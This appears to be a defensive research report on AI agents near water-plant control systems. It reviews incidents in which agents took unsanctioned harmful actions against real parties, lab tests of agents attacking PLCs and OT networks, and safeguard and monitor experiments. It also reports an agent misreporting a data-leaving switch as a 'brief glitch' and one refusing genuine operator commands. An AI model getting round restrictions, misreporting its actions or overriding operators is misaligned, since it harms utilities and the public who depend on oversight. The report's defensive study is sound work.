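There are good reasons not to apply these cases directly to a waterworks. The most serious cases occurred in cybersecurity tests, where developers had told the models to break into something and had switched off safeguards that released products have. An agent that schedules pumps has no instruction to attack anything. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Its models also kept to their assigned tasks and did not try to hide what they had done.

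The gym member wanted a place in a class, and Lemkin wanted a working program. Nobody had asked either agent for an attack, but both took harmful steps that the users had not requested. The web-form cases also arose in evaluations and internal use that Anthropic distinguishes from its more severe cybersecurity incidents. Together, these cases suggest that agents' persistence is not only a product of hacking tests.

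Longer tasks may increase the risk. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Staff using one such model internally saw new kinds of failure that its tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. A scheduling agent that works every night for a year would have many more opportunities to take them than an agent that answers a single question.

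None of these reports gives a failure rate for a plant. Nine failures in 43 runs is 21%, but the agents in those runs had internet access and a difficult hacking task. Four incidents among 481 million transcripts is a tiny share, but most of the models in those transcripts may have had no access to a real system. Neither figure measures what matters for the utility, which is how often its own agent would do harm when something blocks its task and another way to complete it is available.

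Newer models appear to behave better. In Anthropic's simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how well the simulation predicts behaviour on real systems. Even if models improved much further, the utility would still need limits that don't depend on which model its supplier uses.

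The strongest reason to expect some of this behavior to carry over to an IT/OT boundary is that the boundary works mainly by restricting what gets through. It rejects logins, drops messages and limits values. An agent that treats a restriction as a problem to solve will look for paths the restriction doesn't cover. A data diode, a missing account or a float switch, however, gives the agent no way to negotiate or work around the restriction on that path.

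### The missing industrial case

As of 5 December 2026, there was no known public report of an organisation's own AI agent moving industrial equipment by mistake. This finding is based on company disclosures, government notices and press coverage, not an exhaustive search of incident databases. Even an exhaustive search would leave gaps, because the OECD's monitor, for example, draws on news reports and would miss an event that a plant did not make public.

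The lack of reported incidents involving industrial equipment may mean that few agents can command it. Agents may also cause incidents that staff fail to recognise or companies keep quiet. A hypothetical calculation shows why the lack of reports cannot establish which explanation is correct. Suppose 50 agents can change settings in plants, and each has a 1% chance of making a harmful error in a year. The expected number of errors is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. If the errors were independent and all became public, the chance of a year with no reports would still be about 61%.

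Suppose there are 5,000 such agents, which would make 50 errors a year on average. If 1 error in 100 became public, the expected number of reports a year would again be 0.5, and the chance of a year with no reports would again be about 61%. If 1 error in 10 became public, there would be five reports a year on average, and the chance of a year with none would be below 1%, so the record counts against this combination.

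Other evidence suggests that limited access is the main explanation on the command route. CISA and its partners say language models and agents are used mostly on business networks, and Krans and Idzikowski describe most industrial deployments as early trials in which an operator still makes the decisions. The official advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks may also have kept some agents away from equipment, though nobody has measured its effect.

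That explanation is weaker for the data and dependency routes, where an agent needs no access to OT. Companies already use language models to analyse exported plant data and agents to run business processes. At least one has probably produced a bad forecast that someone followed, or disrupted a server that a plant needed. Staff would probably record the bad forecast as a planning error and the disruption as an IT outage, much as staff at the smaller Polish heat plant at first blamed an attack on a contractor's mistake.

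If companies give more agents permission to write to operational technology (OT), limited access will be less of a reason for the lack of reported agent incidents there, and a utility will have less reason to find that lack reassuring. Plants could make the incident record more informative by checking, after every unexplained stop or wrong set point, whether an agent had accessed the schedule, account or server involved.

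## Laboratory tests of AI agents on control systems

No public report describes a company's own agent moving industrial equipment by mistake, but researchers have watched agents move it when told to. They set up a test network or controller, gave the agent a harmful goal and recorded how far it got. For the water utility, the most useful part of each result is where the agents stopped or slowed down. That could be on the way through the office network, at unfamiliar control equipment, or at the last step, where the agent has to use its access to make a lasting change in the water level.

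### Getting from the office to the plant

Booz Allen's October 2026 trial covers the longest route, from the edge of a network to the control of physical equipment. Townsend reports that AI models attempted eight scenarios on unfamiliar industrial systems in an isolated OT laboratory and met every objective. They went from a compromise at the network's edge to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes, found other routes when blocked, and moved physical equipment within minutes. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) gives the same figure for breaching the control networks and manipulating the equipment together, whereas Townsend gives it only for reaching the network.

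Because the models met every objective, the trial can't show which obstacle came closest to stopping them. How well the result applies to a real plant also depends on how the laboratory divided its networks, whether anyone was defending them, and whether a separate safety system protected the equipment. Without those details, the 16-minute result shows how fast an agent can be, but it can't be used to estimate how long a well-built DMZ would keep an agent out.

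The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on two cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. The Last Ones simulates a corporate network, and taking it over requires 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours of human work. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview took over the corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It never completed Cooling Tower. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it got stuck in the IT sections of that range, not on the OT tasks. The failure is therefore weak evidence of whether the model could operate a plant.

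A month later, the IT sections no longer reliably stopped the model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version completed the Cooling Tower industrial range in 3 of 10 attempts and the corporate network in 6 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* gives the same result for Cooling Tower.

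Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even a 30% rate would be serious on a network where nobody notices failures. At that rate, if attempts were independent, an intruder who could make five would have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once. AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, so an agent there faces no penalty for failed attempts that defenders could detect.

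Booz Allen had already published a more detailed test of attacks on an office network in September. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) tested whether 18 American and Chinese models could break into the network, and scored them from the network's logs rather than the models' reports. All but one got in. Four went on to take control of the central directory, another four moved from one machine to others, and the rest stalled earlier. Only Claude Mythos completed the takeover from outside without a stolen login. When it started with an employee's login, it gained administrator control every time. Booz Allen has since tested newer models and revised the rankings.

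This network was not a plant, but anyone who controlled the office directory could use its credentials to get into any plant that shares it. A plant with separate accounts would require another login, and SecurityWeek reports that one such login stopped the Monterrey attacker.

### Operating unfamiliar equipment

An agent that gets onto the control network still has to work out how to communicate with the devices there. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested this on digital substations, where computers protect and switch parts of a power grid. Of its 81 tasks, 30 had the agent read configuration files, 30 had it examine recorded network traffic, and 21 had it find or change something on a simulated live device. The agents started with the files or with a connection to the device, so they did not have to cross a boundary to reach them. When a task required changing the device,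 a program the agent could not access checked whether the device's state had changed.

With only general-purpose tools, GPT-5.1, the best of the five models, succeeded in 95.7% of runs on the file tasks and 60.1% on the live ones. Qwen3.5, which anyone can download, succeeded in 80.5% on the file tasks and 25.5% on the live ones. The models handled the vocabulary of the substation standard well but had more trouble keeping track of a long series of steps, and they often tried to change read-only values. The hardest tasks included altering protection settings and falsifying measurements.

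When Keppler and colleagues then supplied tools made for substation communications, GPT-5.1's success rate on the live tasks rose to 98.1% and Qwen3.5's to 82.4%. Most of the difficulty had therefore come from the lack of suitable tools. That lack offers little protection, because such tools have to be written only once.

Ready-made tools also helped in a simulated water plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes work in summer 2025 at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Researchers there built tools for Claude Sonnet 4 and then had it reproduce attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, so that defenders could improve their controls and test them against the same attack. They estimate that the reconstruction took three hours instead of several weeks. When one of the tools failed, Claude switched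 to another known technique that did the same job.

Anthropic gives no success rate for this work. The result shows how much time an agent can save specialists who already know the plant and the attack, but not what it could do for someone who knows neither. Sonnet 4 is also much less capable than current models.

The most informative test used real controllers. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) connected four commercial PLCs, each from a different manufacturer, to simulated processes: a single tank, a heater, a vessel where both level and temperature matter, and four linked tanks. The agents started with a network connection to the PLC, a description of the process, a harmful goal and live readings. They did not know which protocol the PLC used or which of its stored values controlled what. Each run ended after 100 actions or an hour. To succeed, the agent had to keep the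 process in the harmful state for 30 consecutive seconds.

Five models tried every combination of PLC and process three times, which makes 4 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 240 runs. Zhou and colleagues scored them from network records and the process itself:

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Runs lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Found the PLC's communication service | 191 | 49 |
| Read data from the PLC | 142 | 49 |
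| Changed any value | 141 | 1 |
| Changed a value that affects the process | 137 | 4 |
| Kept the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 | 22 |
| Kept it in the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 | 40 |

Of the 240 runs, 98 (41%) failed during the first two stages, before the agent had read anything. Nearly all of these failures were on two of the four PLCs. Only 12 of the 60 runs on each of those two produced a reading, compared with 60 and 58 on the others. GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were the only models that got data from the two difficult PLCs.

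Zhou and colleagues advise against relying on unusual controllers to keep a plant safe. When they replaced the PLCs with software versions that all used one common protocol, an agent changed a value that affects the process in every one of 60 runs. They say that unfamiliar interfaces slow an agent down, but they expect this effect to fade. They also cannot tell what made two of the PLCs difficult, because each combination of protocol, settings and available software appeared on only one controller.

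The middle of the table may matter more to an owner. Once an agent could read from a PLC, it could almost always write to it too, because the researchers had left the controllers open to changes. An owner could intervene at this stage with read-only data points or a rule that only approved workstations can make changes. Zhou and colleagues recommend separating read and write access but did not test how well this works.

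### Producing a lasting physical effect

Changing a value in a PLC may not change the process for long. The control program keeps running and may correct the disturbance, or another variable may respond in a way the agent did not expect. Of the 137 runs in which an agent changed a relevant value, 62 failed to produce the intended lasting effect.

The agents' success varied by process. In the single tank, agents that had changed a relevant value then held the harmful level in 25 of 34 runs. In the four linked tanks, they did so in 11 of 33, because raising the level in one tank disturbs the others. Results for the heater and the level-and-temperature vessel fell in between. Agents could usually disturb these two processes but often could not hold them in the intended state.

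This fits what investigators see in real attacks. According to Help Net Security, researchers at the security company Kaspersky think many attempts on industrial systems look "timid, lazy, or clumsy". They say the attackers who reach machinery are distinguished by whether they understood it well enough to break it.

The physical process, however, was little obstacle to the strongest model, GPT 5.5, which changed a relevant value in 40 of its 48 runs and caused a lasting effect in 38 of those 40. The other four models together caused one in 37 of the 97 runs in which they changed a relevant value. An average over all five models therefore greatly overstates how well the process defended against GPT 5.5. GPT 5.5 was less consistent than its totals suggest. It succeeded at least once with each of the 16 combinations of PLC and process, but in all three repetitions with only 9 of them. For an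 attacker who can try again, succeeding at least once matters more than succeeding every time.

In a further experiment on the two easier PLCs, Zhou and colleagues gave the agents more detailed readings, including the internal state of the control loop. The agents were no better at communicating with the controllers, but once they had changed a relevant value, they produced a lasting effect in 57 of 89 runs, compared with 38 of 86 with the less detailed readings. This is a reason not to give one account both detailed plant data and write permission. The utility's reporting agent can have the full historian copy if it has no write permission, and the scheduling agent can probably do its work with a few figures.

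The PLCs' own protection did not prevent the successful runs. In some processes, the harmful state began before the programmed protection was due to act. In others, the harmful state was a combination of conditions, such as high level with high temperature, that the program did not check for. Zhou and colleagues recommend safety mechanisms that do not depend on values an intruder could change through the same interface. Even an independent safety system would have missed these states if engineers had set it to the same limits.

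The researchers set their own definition of "harmful". The tanks were simulated, so nothing was physically damaged, and a real tank held for 30 seconds slightly below the point that triggers its protection might not be damaged either. In a fast process, even the five-second disturbance could be too long.

Attack plans are weaker evidence than the results above. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked them to piece together complete attack plans. Three of the models succeeded in about 90% of attempts. Three others that the researchers counted among the most advanced succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%, and the best American model available for download succeeded in 5.2%. Nobody carried out the plans, and even a sound plan could fail at the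 equipment. In Zhou and colleagues' test, 62 runs failed after the agent had already changed a relevant value.

Frenos made 2,520 attempts at complete plans, enough to establish that the models differ greatly. But the models are not named, so nobody can check why supposedly advanced ones did so badly. They may have lacked the knowledge, or some may have refused. Harry Thomas, the company's co-founder, said that the researchers used a fairly simple set-up and that better supporting software could have raised the scores. Booz Allen found that, on its office network, Claude Sonnet with such software rivalled Claude Mythos. A low score may therefore apply only to a particular combination of model and tools, and an attacker can use different tools.

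### What the tests left out

The tests differ so much in their conditions that ranking them by success rate would be misleading:

| Test | Access at the start | Active defenders | Network separation | Separate safety system | Interest of those running it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booz Allen, October 2026 | A compromise at the network's edge | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Sells OT security |
| AISI's Cooling Tower | A simulated network with IT sections to cross | None | IT and OT sections; strength unclear | Unclear | Government body |
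| Zhou and colleagues | A network connection to the PLC | None | Agents started past it | None; protection was part of the PLC's program | University researchers |
| Keppler and colleagues | Files, or a connection to the device | None | Agents started past it | None | University researchers |
| Anthropic and the national laboratory | Tools built by the researchers | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Anthropic sells Claude |
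| Frenos | Information about the target | None, since nobody carried out the plans | Only on paper | Only on paper | Sells security products |

The two tests with the most detailed equipment descriptions both left out the boundary between information and operational technology. Zhou and colleagues started with the agent already able to contact the PLC, which a DMZ, broker or diode is meant to prevent. Their 31% success rate applies to a plant where those controls have failed or where someone has connected a PLC to the internet. Multiplying that rate by the success rate from an office network test would not help much in estimating success over the whole route, because the models and tools differed, and an agent that took ten hours to get through the office network might behave differently from one that started fresh at the controller.

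The most important omission from these tests is active defenders. Most traffic in a plant is repetitive, so failed connections to a controller are unusual, and the agents made many of them. On one of the difficult PLCs, the runs that found the communication service took a median of 37.5 actions to do so. Zhou and colleagues suggest monitoring for failed connections. They also suggest that operators might step in at the stage reached by the 40 runs that disturbed the process without achieving the final goal, though they did not measure how much time operators would have. Paul Shaver of Armadin, another security firm, told Sabin that agents can already explore a network and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily setting off alarms. Both could be right, since an agent can read data unnoticed and still produce detectable failures when it tries to connect.

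Booz Allen's September test comes closest to including a defence. The company describes that office network as defended, and it used intrusion detection sensors, among other sources, to verify what the models had done. But recording an intrusion for researchers doesn't show whether a person would have disconnected the intruder. A fair test of monitoring would have to let someone respond and measure how often the response came in time.

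Laboratory tests count some outcomes as failed attacks that a plant would count as incidents. For example, an agent that stops the pump by mistake has failed at its task of overfilling the water tower, but the town still loses its supply. Sabin notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic, so even an unsuccessful attack might disrupt them. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the AI-assisted work in a September 2026 controller study took hours and left the device unusable.

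Most of the commercial interests involved favor results that make the threat look urgent. Booz Allen's *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises the company's services for protecting control systems, and Booz Allen (2026) launched its September report together with a product for defending against autonomous attackers. Frenos also gains customers if the threat looks urgent. The companies' results may still be correct, but these interests are a reason to give more weight to the two university tests, the only ones here whose methods outsiders can examine.

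All the figures may already understate what agents can do. The success rate on Cooling Tower rose from zero to three in ten within about a month, and stronger models have come out since. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents acted against real people and organisations during one of them, and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October.

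### From an attacking agent to a company's own

In all these tests, researchers told the agent to attack, so the results estimate how often an agent succeeds once it tries to cause harm. A water utility assessing its own scheduling agent also needs to know how often that agent would try something harmful, which tests of attacking skill cannot measure.

The risk depends heavily on how often the agent tries to get round a restriction, as some invented figures show. Suppose the scheduling agent runs every night and 80% of its attempts succeed, roughly GPT 5.5's rate in Zhou and colleagues' test. If it tries on one night in 1,000, the utility can expect 365 × 0.001 × 0.8 ≈ 0.29 successful attempts a year, or about one every three and a half years. If it tries on one night in 100,000, the expected interval is about 340 years, even though the laboratory success rate is the same.

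The best evidence about how often agents attempt unsanctioned actions comes from accidents during testing. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a single hacking task that the institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic counted nine such runs out of 43 for Claude Mythos 5. If both counts come from the same incident, as seems likely, the other models did it in only one of 79 runs. The choice of model would then strongly affect behaviour, apart from any difference in skill. However, neither rate applies to an agent that plans pumping.

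A hijacked agent is closer to the agents in the laboratory because someone has given it a harmful goal, though it may still refuse. Zhou and colleagues counted refusals as failures, so their results do not distinguish refusal from inability. Booz Allen found that one of OpenAI's general models refused a task that a version tuned for security work carried out. The utility cannot count on refusal, as the Monterrey case showed, especially when a request, such as lowering tomorrow's set point, does not look like an attack.

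The utility's own agent may also not face the obstacles that the laboratory agents did. Having to discover how to communicate with a PLC stopped 98 of Zhou and colleagues' runs, but the utility has already given its scheduling agent a working connection. Another 62 runs failed partly because the agents had to hold the process in place against a control program that might counteract their changes. If the scheduling agent enters a wrong set point, the PLC itself starts and stops the pump to keep the water at that level, and can do so all night.

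An agent with that permission could therefore do lasting harm with very little of the skill these tests measure. The broker's limits on values, the operator's approval of larger changes and the independent trip on the tank are meant to contain its mistakes, but Zhou and colleagues' experiments included none of these safeguards.

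## Experiments with safeguards on agents' actions

Zhou and colleagues let their agents write directly to the PLCs. Other researchers have put a checking program between the agent and the equipment. The program may apply fixed rules, predict what a command would do, or limit the agent to a short list of actions. Few of these experiments involved a deliberate attack, and hardly any used industrial equipment, so they are better evidence of how such checks work than of how well the checks would protect a plant.

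### Fixed rules for each tool call

An agent acts through tool calls, structured requests that name a tool and supply values for it. Under this design, each call first goes to a server whose rules the agent cannot change. The server checks the request's format, reads the machine's current state and applies every rule to the requested change. It then either sends the command to the machine or returns an error. The agent can try another value after an error, but the server applies the same rules to each attempt.

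Research laboratories have built such checks for their instruments. *APEXA* (2026) describes an agent at a synchrotron, a large machine that produces intense X-rays. Before any motor moves, the server checks the motor's limit switches and permitted range, and the size, speed and duration of the move. The researchers tested these checks with four models from three companies to confirm that they work whichever model sends the command.

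In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), an agent runs a machine that coats mirrors. Its commands pass through the same interlocks as commands from the operators' panels, so nobody has to maintain a second set of rules. The researchers have not tested the interlocks against deliberate attempts to break them. The interlocks also do not model the coating process, so a command that is safe for the machine can still ruin the mirror.

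Checking only the format of a request gives much less protection. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) treats this check as the lowest of four layers, below hardware interlocks, operator approval and the facility's policy. The software in that design accepts requests from any program that calls it, so a well-formed request from an intruder's program would pass.

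Rules also need to take account of what the machine is doing. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, tested how much this matters. One of their commands sets a machine's speed to 100 revolutions a minute. It is acceptable while the light curtain, a protective beam across the machine's opening, is clear, and forbidden while something blocks the beam. They wrote 15 commands like this for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door, and paired each with two machine states that required opposite answers. A judge scored a pair only by getting both answers right. The judges were four freely downloadable language models and a simple program that applied the rules directly:

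| Judge | Command only | Command and rules | Command, rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule program | – | – | 15 |

Without the machine state, the two cases in a pair look identical, so no judge can reliably get both right. The three isolated successes came from random variation between repeated answers. With the state, the best model still missed two pairs and the worst refused nearly everything. The rule program scored perfectly, but the same rules had defined the correct answers. Its score therefore shows that the information was sufficient, but doesn't show that the rules would keep a real machine safe.

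Taukoor and colleagues also tried two general-purpose safety filters, models that read a request and flag harmful content. One flagged none of 28 commands that would break an interlock. The other flagged 12 of them, but also 26 of 49 commands that the researchers had labelled harmless, so a plant that used it to block commands would lose about half its ordinary ones. It did much better on commands that openly asked to bypass a protection, missing only 2 of 87.

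All four judges were small models, and a leading model would probably do better. But Taukoor and colleagues used only correct, current readings, and they sent no command to any machine, real or simulated. They add that a real system must prevent the state from changing between the check and the action, since someone could step through the light curtain in that interval.

Suppose a rule forbids lowering the water tower's set point while one pump is out for repair. The server has to get the pump's status from the plant rather than from the scheduling agent, because a hijacked agent could falsely report that both pumps were working.

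### Predicting the effect before acting

A simulation check is meant to catch commands that satisfy every rule about allowed values but would still have an unwanted effect later. The checking program copies the current state of the process into a model, applies the proposed command to the model and compares the predicted result with the safety limits. The real equipment receives the command only if the predicted result is within those limits.

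*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system for laboratory robots that runs every block of commands on a digital twin before running it on the real workbench. The twin is a software copy that follows the workbench's state. It tracks distinct states, which helps it catch logistical errors, but continuous changes, such as those in a water level, are harder to predict.

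Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Agentic Control*, attempted such predictions with recordings from an experimental water treatment plant. Their system works in five steps:

1. TimesFM, a forecasting model from Google, predicts a tank's level over the next 24 time steps.
2. If the predicted peak is above 1,000 mm, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite proposes three ways to drain the tank, each with a rate and a duration.
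3. A fixed check rejects any proposal that would add water, drain faster than 60 mm a step, or last less than 5 steps or more than 50.
4. The system subtracts the proposed drainage from the forecast. Draining 40 mm a step for 5 steps, for example, lowers the forecast by 40 mm after the first step and by 200 mm from the fifth onwards.
5. It chooses the proposal with the lowest predicted peak, or does nothing if none improves on the original forecast.

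Gopali and colleagues ran 15 trials, altering the recorded levels to imitate a sudden rise, a slow drift or a noisy signal. They report that the system prevented five breaches of the 1,000 mm limit (33%). When they replaced TimesFM with a conventional neural network, the system prevented four (27%) with one network and two (13%) with another.

These percentages include trials in which the forecaster predicted no breach and the system did nothing. The system prevented five of the eight breaches that TimesFM predicted, all four that one conventional network predicted, and two of the six that the other predicted. No one observed a tank staying below the limit. A breach counted as prevented if the system's own forecast, minus the drainage it assumed, stayed below 1,000 mm. The system therefore has more chances to prevent breaches when its forecaster predicts more of them.

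Gopali and colleagues also credit the forecaster with blocking proposals to add water to a tank that was about to overflow, but the simpler, fixed check in step 3 already forbids adding water. In step 4, added water would raise any forecast, whether or not the forecast was accurate. They acknowledge that the subtraction in step 4 ignores changes in inflow, the behaviour of water in pipes and sensor delays.

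A more serious problem is that the planner and the forecaster rely on the same level readings. Gopali and colleagues describe the slow drift and the noise as sensor faults, so the true level might have been normal. The system ordered a drain in three of the drift and noise trials, and two of those three count among its five successes.

Suppose the water tower's level sensor reads 4 metres when the true level is 3. The agent proposes draining 1 metre. The simulation starts from 4 metres, predicts a final level of 3 and allows the drain, but the tower ends up at 2. A separate low-level float switch could stop the drain because it does not use the faulty reading.

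Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested a fuller version of the idea on a simulated mixing plant with four tanks. When a fault occurs, one language model agent chooses a state to recover to and another chooses which pumps and valves to switch on. The plan then runs in a simulation, and fixed rules check the result against the interlocks and operating limits. A rejected plan goes back to the agents with the reason it failed. If they find no acceptable plan in time, a safety system takes over.

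Across five types of fault, the agents recovered in all 50 runs with GPT-4.1-mini and in 41 of 50 with the older GPT-4o-mini. (The published totals of 60 and 51 apparently include ten runs without a fault.) Half the failures involved a worn pump. The agents identified all the equipment they needed but often switched on the worn pump as well. Sending the plan back with an explanation fixed only 44% of the runs that needed correction for this fault.

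A run took 33 seconds on average with the newer model and 41 with the older one. That delay is acceptable for a mixing tank, and if the check rejects a good plan, the main consequence is probably a halted batch. In a plant that supplies heat or water continuously, the same handover to the safety system could interrupt the supply.

The plant in this experiment was itself a simulation, so the results do not show what happens when the simulation used for checking differs from the real process. The agents and the checking simulation also received the same diagnosis of the fault, which Vyas and colleagues assumed to be correct. A wrong diagnosis would mislead both, much like the false level reading at the tower.

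### A short list of permitted actions

An owner can also list in advance every action an agent may take. In *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) tested this for connected devices under attack. Their agents could choose only from ten security measures, such as blocking a sender or dividing the network.

Language model agents suggest defensive measures suited to the attack. A fixed program discards combinations that conflict or need too much computing power, then selects the best of the rest and decides what order to apply them in. Another language model turns the selection into a plan. A fixed gate checks the plan, and another language model audits it. If the plan fails, the device falls back on a basic defence, such as limiting the rate of traffic.

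On ten small computers that replayed recorded attacks, the gate rejected 496 of 500 plans in one run and 995 of 1,000 in another. Jamshidi and colleagues interpret this as strict enforcement, and no conflicting combination got through. But the agents' plans took effect in only nine of the 1,500 decisions. The fallback handled the rest, and a device could apply the fallback without a language model or the typical 22-second wait for a decision.

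The recorded reasons account for only 22 of the 496 rejections and 40 of the 995. The most common recorded reason was that the plan listed the measures in the wrong order. The fixed program had already computed the right order, so using it to write the plan would have avoided those rejections.

The researchers also told the system which attack was under way, so the test does not show how it would handle a wrong diagnosis or an unfamiliar attack. They did not test how well the chosen measures stopped attacks, and none of the devices controlled an industrial process. In a plant, even an approved measure could do harm. For example, blocking a sender might cut off the SCADA server, leaving the operators unable to monitor the tower.

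A list can also specify who must start each action. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes an agent that helps engineers program PLCs, demonstrated on a small sorting machine. The agent can give advice freely and shows code on request. An engineer must start the compilation test and must confirm before anything goes to the controller, which is the step with physical consequences. The protection still depends on how carefully the engineer reads the code.

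### Agents that defend the plant

Some researchers want agents to respond to intruders directly, because people may be too slow. Le and Stadler (2026) built such an agent at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and describe it in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*. They trained the agent, which is not a language model, by reinforcement learning, in which a program repeatedly tries actions and learns which ones lead to the lowest total penalty.

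One experiment used software copies of three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks on a divided network. Every 30 seconds, the agent received six counts of network traffic and chose one of seven actions. It could do nothing or reset one of the three computers, one of the two tank processes, or everything. A reset restarted the target and changed its password and network address, which could briefly interrupt operations.

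The agent cannot observe the intruder directly, so its best version keeps 500 estimates of how far the intrusion has gone and updates them with each new set of counts. Le and Stadler tested it against three kinds of attacker: one that went for the tanks as fast as possible, one that explored first, and one that avoided recently reset machines. In each case its total penalty was close to that of an ideal agent that could observe everything. In simulation, it also did better than a simple rule that resets a machine when the estimated danger exceeds a threshold.

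Whether such an agent should restart a live process depends on the penalties its designers choose. Le and Stadler assign a penalty of 10 points for each 30-second step in which an intruder has tampered with a tank, and 3 points for restarting that tank's process. If the simple rule's threshold equals the restart penalty, the rule restarts the process when 10 × p exceeds 3, where p is the estimated probability of tampering. That means p must be above 30%. At a plant where the restart penalty is three times as large, p would have to be above 90%. If a restart ruined a batch worth more than 10 points, the rule would never restart the process.

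Le and Stadler report total costs but not the number of unnecessary resets, and every test run included an attacker. A real plant has no intruder on most days, but the agent would still make 2,880 decisions a day. If 1 in 1,000 of those were an unnecessary reset, the plant would have about three a day. The researchers leave operational safety and a trial on an industrial test site for future work.

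The experiments also did not cover attacks or networks unlike those in training. In *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, Pogorelec (2026) points out that the best version's estimates depend on a description of how its attacker behaves, so they could be wrong if an intruder behaved differently. Pogorelec suggests that plants could use the estimates without the automatic resets, by showing operators the probability that an intruder has taken over each machine. Operators would then decide whether to restart machines, but the response would be slower.

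An earlier defensive system did face attacks it had not been trained on. In *L2M-AID*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) combined language models with reinforcement learning and tested the system on recordings of the same water treatment plant that Gopali and colleagues used. It detected 97.2% of attacks and raised false alarms in 0.9% of normal cases. It took 29 seconds on average to respond, compared with 125 for a single learning agent. On artificial attacks made to differ from the recorded ones, detection fell to 94.5% and the false alarm rate doubled to 1.8%. If the system made one decision every 30 seconds, a 0.9% rate would mean about 26 false alarms a day.

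Xu and colleagues also report that their system kept the process more stable than the alternatives did. However, the test replayed old data, so no action could change the recorded water level, and it is unclear what the stability score measures. In training, they penalized the system for disturbing the process, but a large enough security benefit could outweigh that penalty, whereas it could not override a fixed limit.

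### Commands that bypass the check

All these safeguards work only if commands pass through them. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, examined whether commands had to do so in a home where agents on local devices controlled lights and switches through a shared message server. The server accepted messages with no sender or a false one, repeats of old messages, and messages sent directly to safety channels. A rogue program could therefore command a device without going through the agent or any check inside it.

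Sending a command to a light and receiving confirmation took 117 milliseconds on average. Zhan and colleagues argue that a monitor could still intervene when a device is slower, such as a motorised valve that takes one or two seconds to move. They measured neither a valve nor a monitor, and they did not test the signed messages and stricter permissions they recommend.

Monitoring had gaps as well. When a phone running one of the agents lost its wireless connection, nobody could observe or reach that agent for about 36 seconds. When the researchers gave the agent more sensor data than its local model could handle, it switched to a cloud model and reported only a "brief glitch". Anyone who had approved the agent because its data stayed on site would not have known that the data was now leaving the site.

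In the same experiment, an agent that had received several forged messages stopped trusting the channel and refused genuine commands from its operator, who had to restore its trust through a separate messaging service. Such a refusal is a nuisance in a home, but at the waterworks, operators would need a way to command the pumps that did not rely on any agent to obey.

### Comparison with a plain command limit

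A broker that accepts only set points within a fixed range needs no language model or forecast. The experiments suggest where something more complicated would help:

| Study | What the check has in common with the agent | What happens after a wrong rejection | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taukoor and colleagues | Nothing, if the plant supplies the machine state | Not tested | None |
| Gopali and colleagues | Level readings | The tank may overflow | None; recorded data |
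| Vyas and colleagues | Diagnosis of the fault | A safety system takes over | None; simulated plant |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Description of the attack | A basic defence runs | Ten small computers, no industrial process |

A numeric comparison enforces simple limits better than a language model does. Taukoor and colleagues gave Mistral 7B the permitted ranges and 35 commands outside them. The model rejected 32, while comparing each value with its permitted range would have caught all 35.

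A plain range limit would fail all 15 pairs because it ignores the machine's state. Making the limit depend on that state still requires no AI, only trustworthy sensors and engineers who know which states matter.

Simulation is most useful when permitted commands can together cause harm over time, or when an early warning leaves time to act. It could show at noon that tonight's set point will leave the tower low by morning, whereas a fixed low-level limit responds only when the water reaches it. None of these studies shows that a simulation can replace the limit, and the false sensor readings are a good reason to keep it. The utility could use the simulation to reject set points that the broker would accept, but not to override the broker's rejections.

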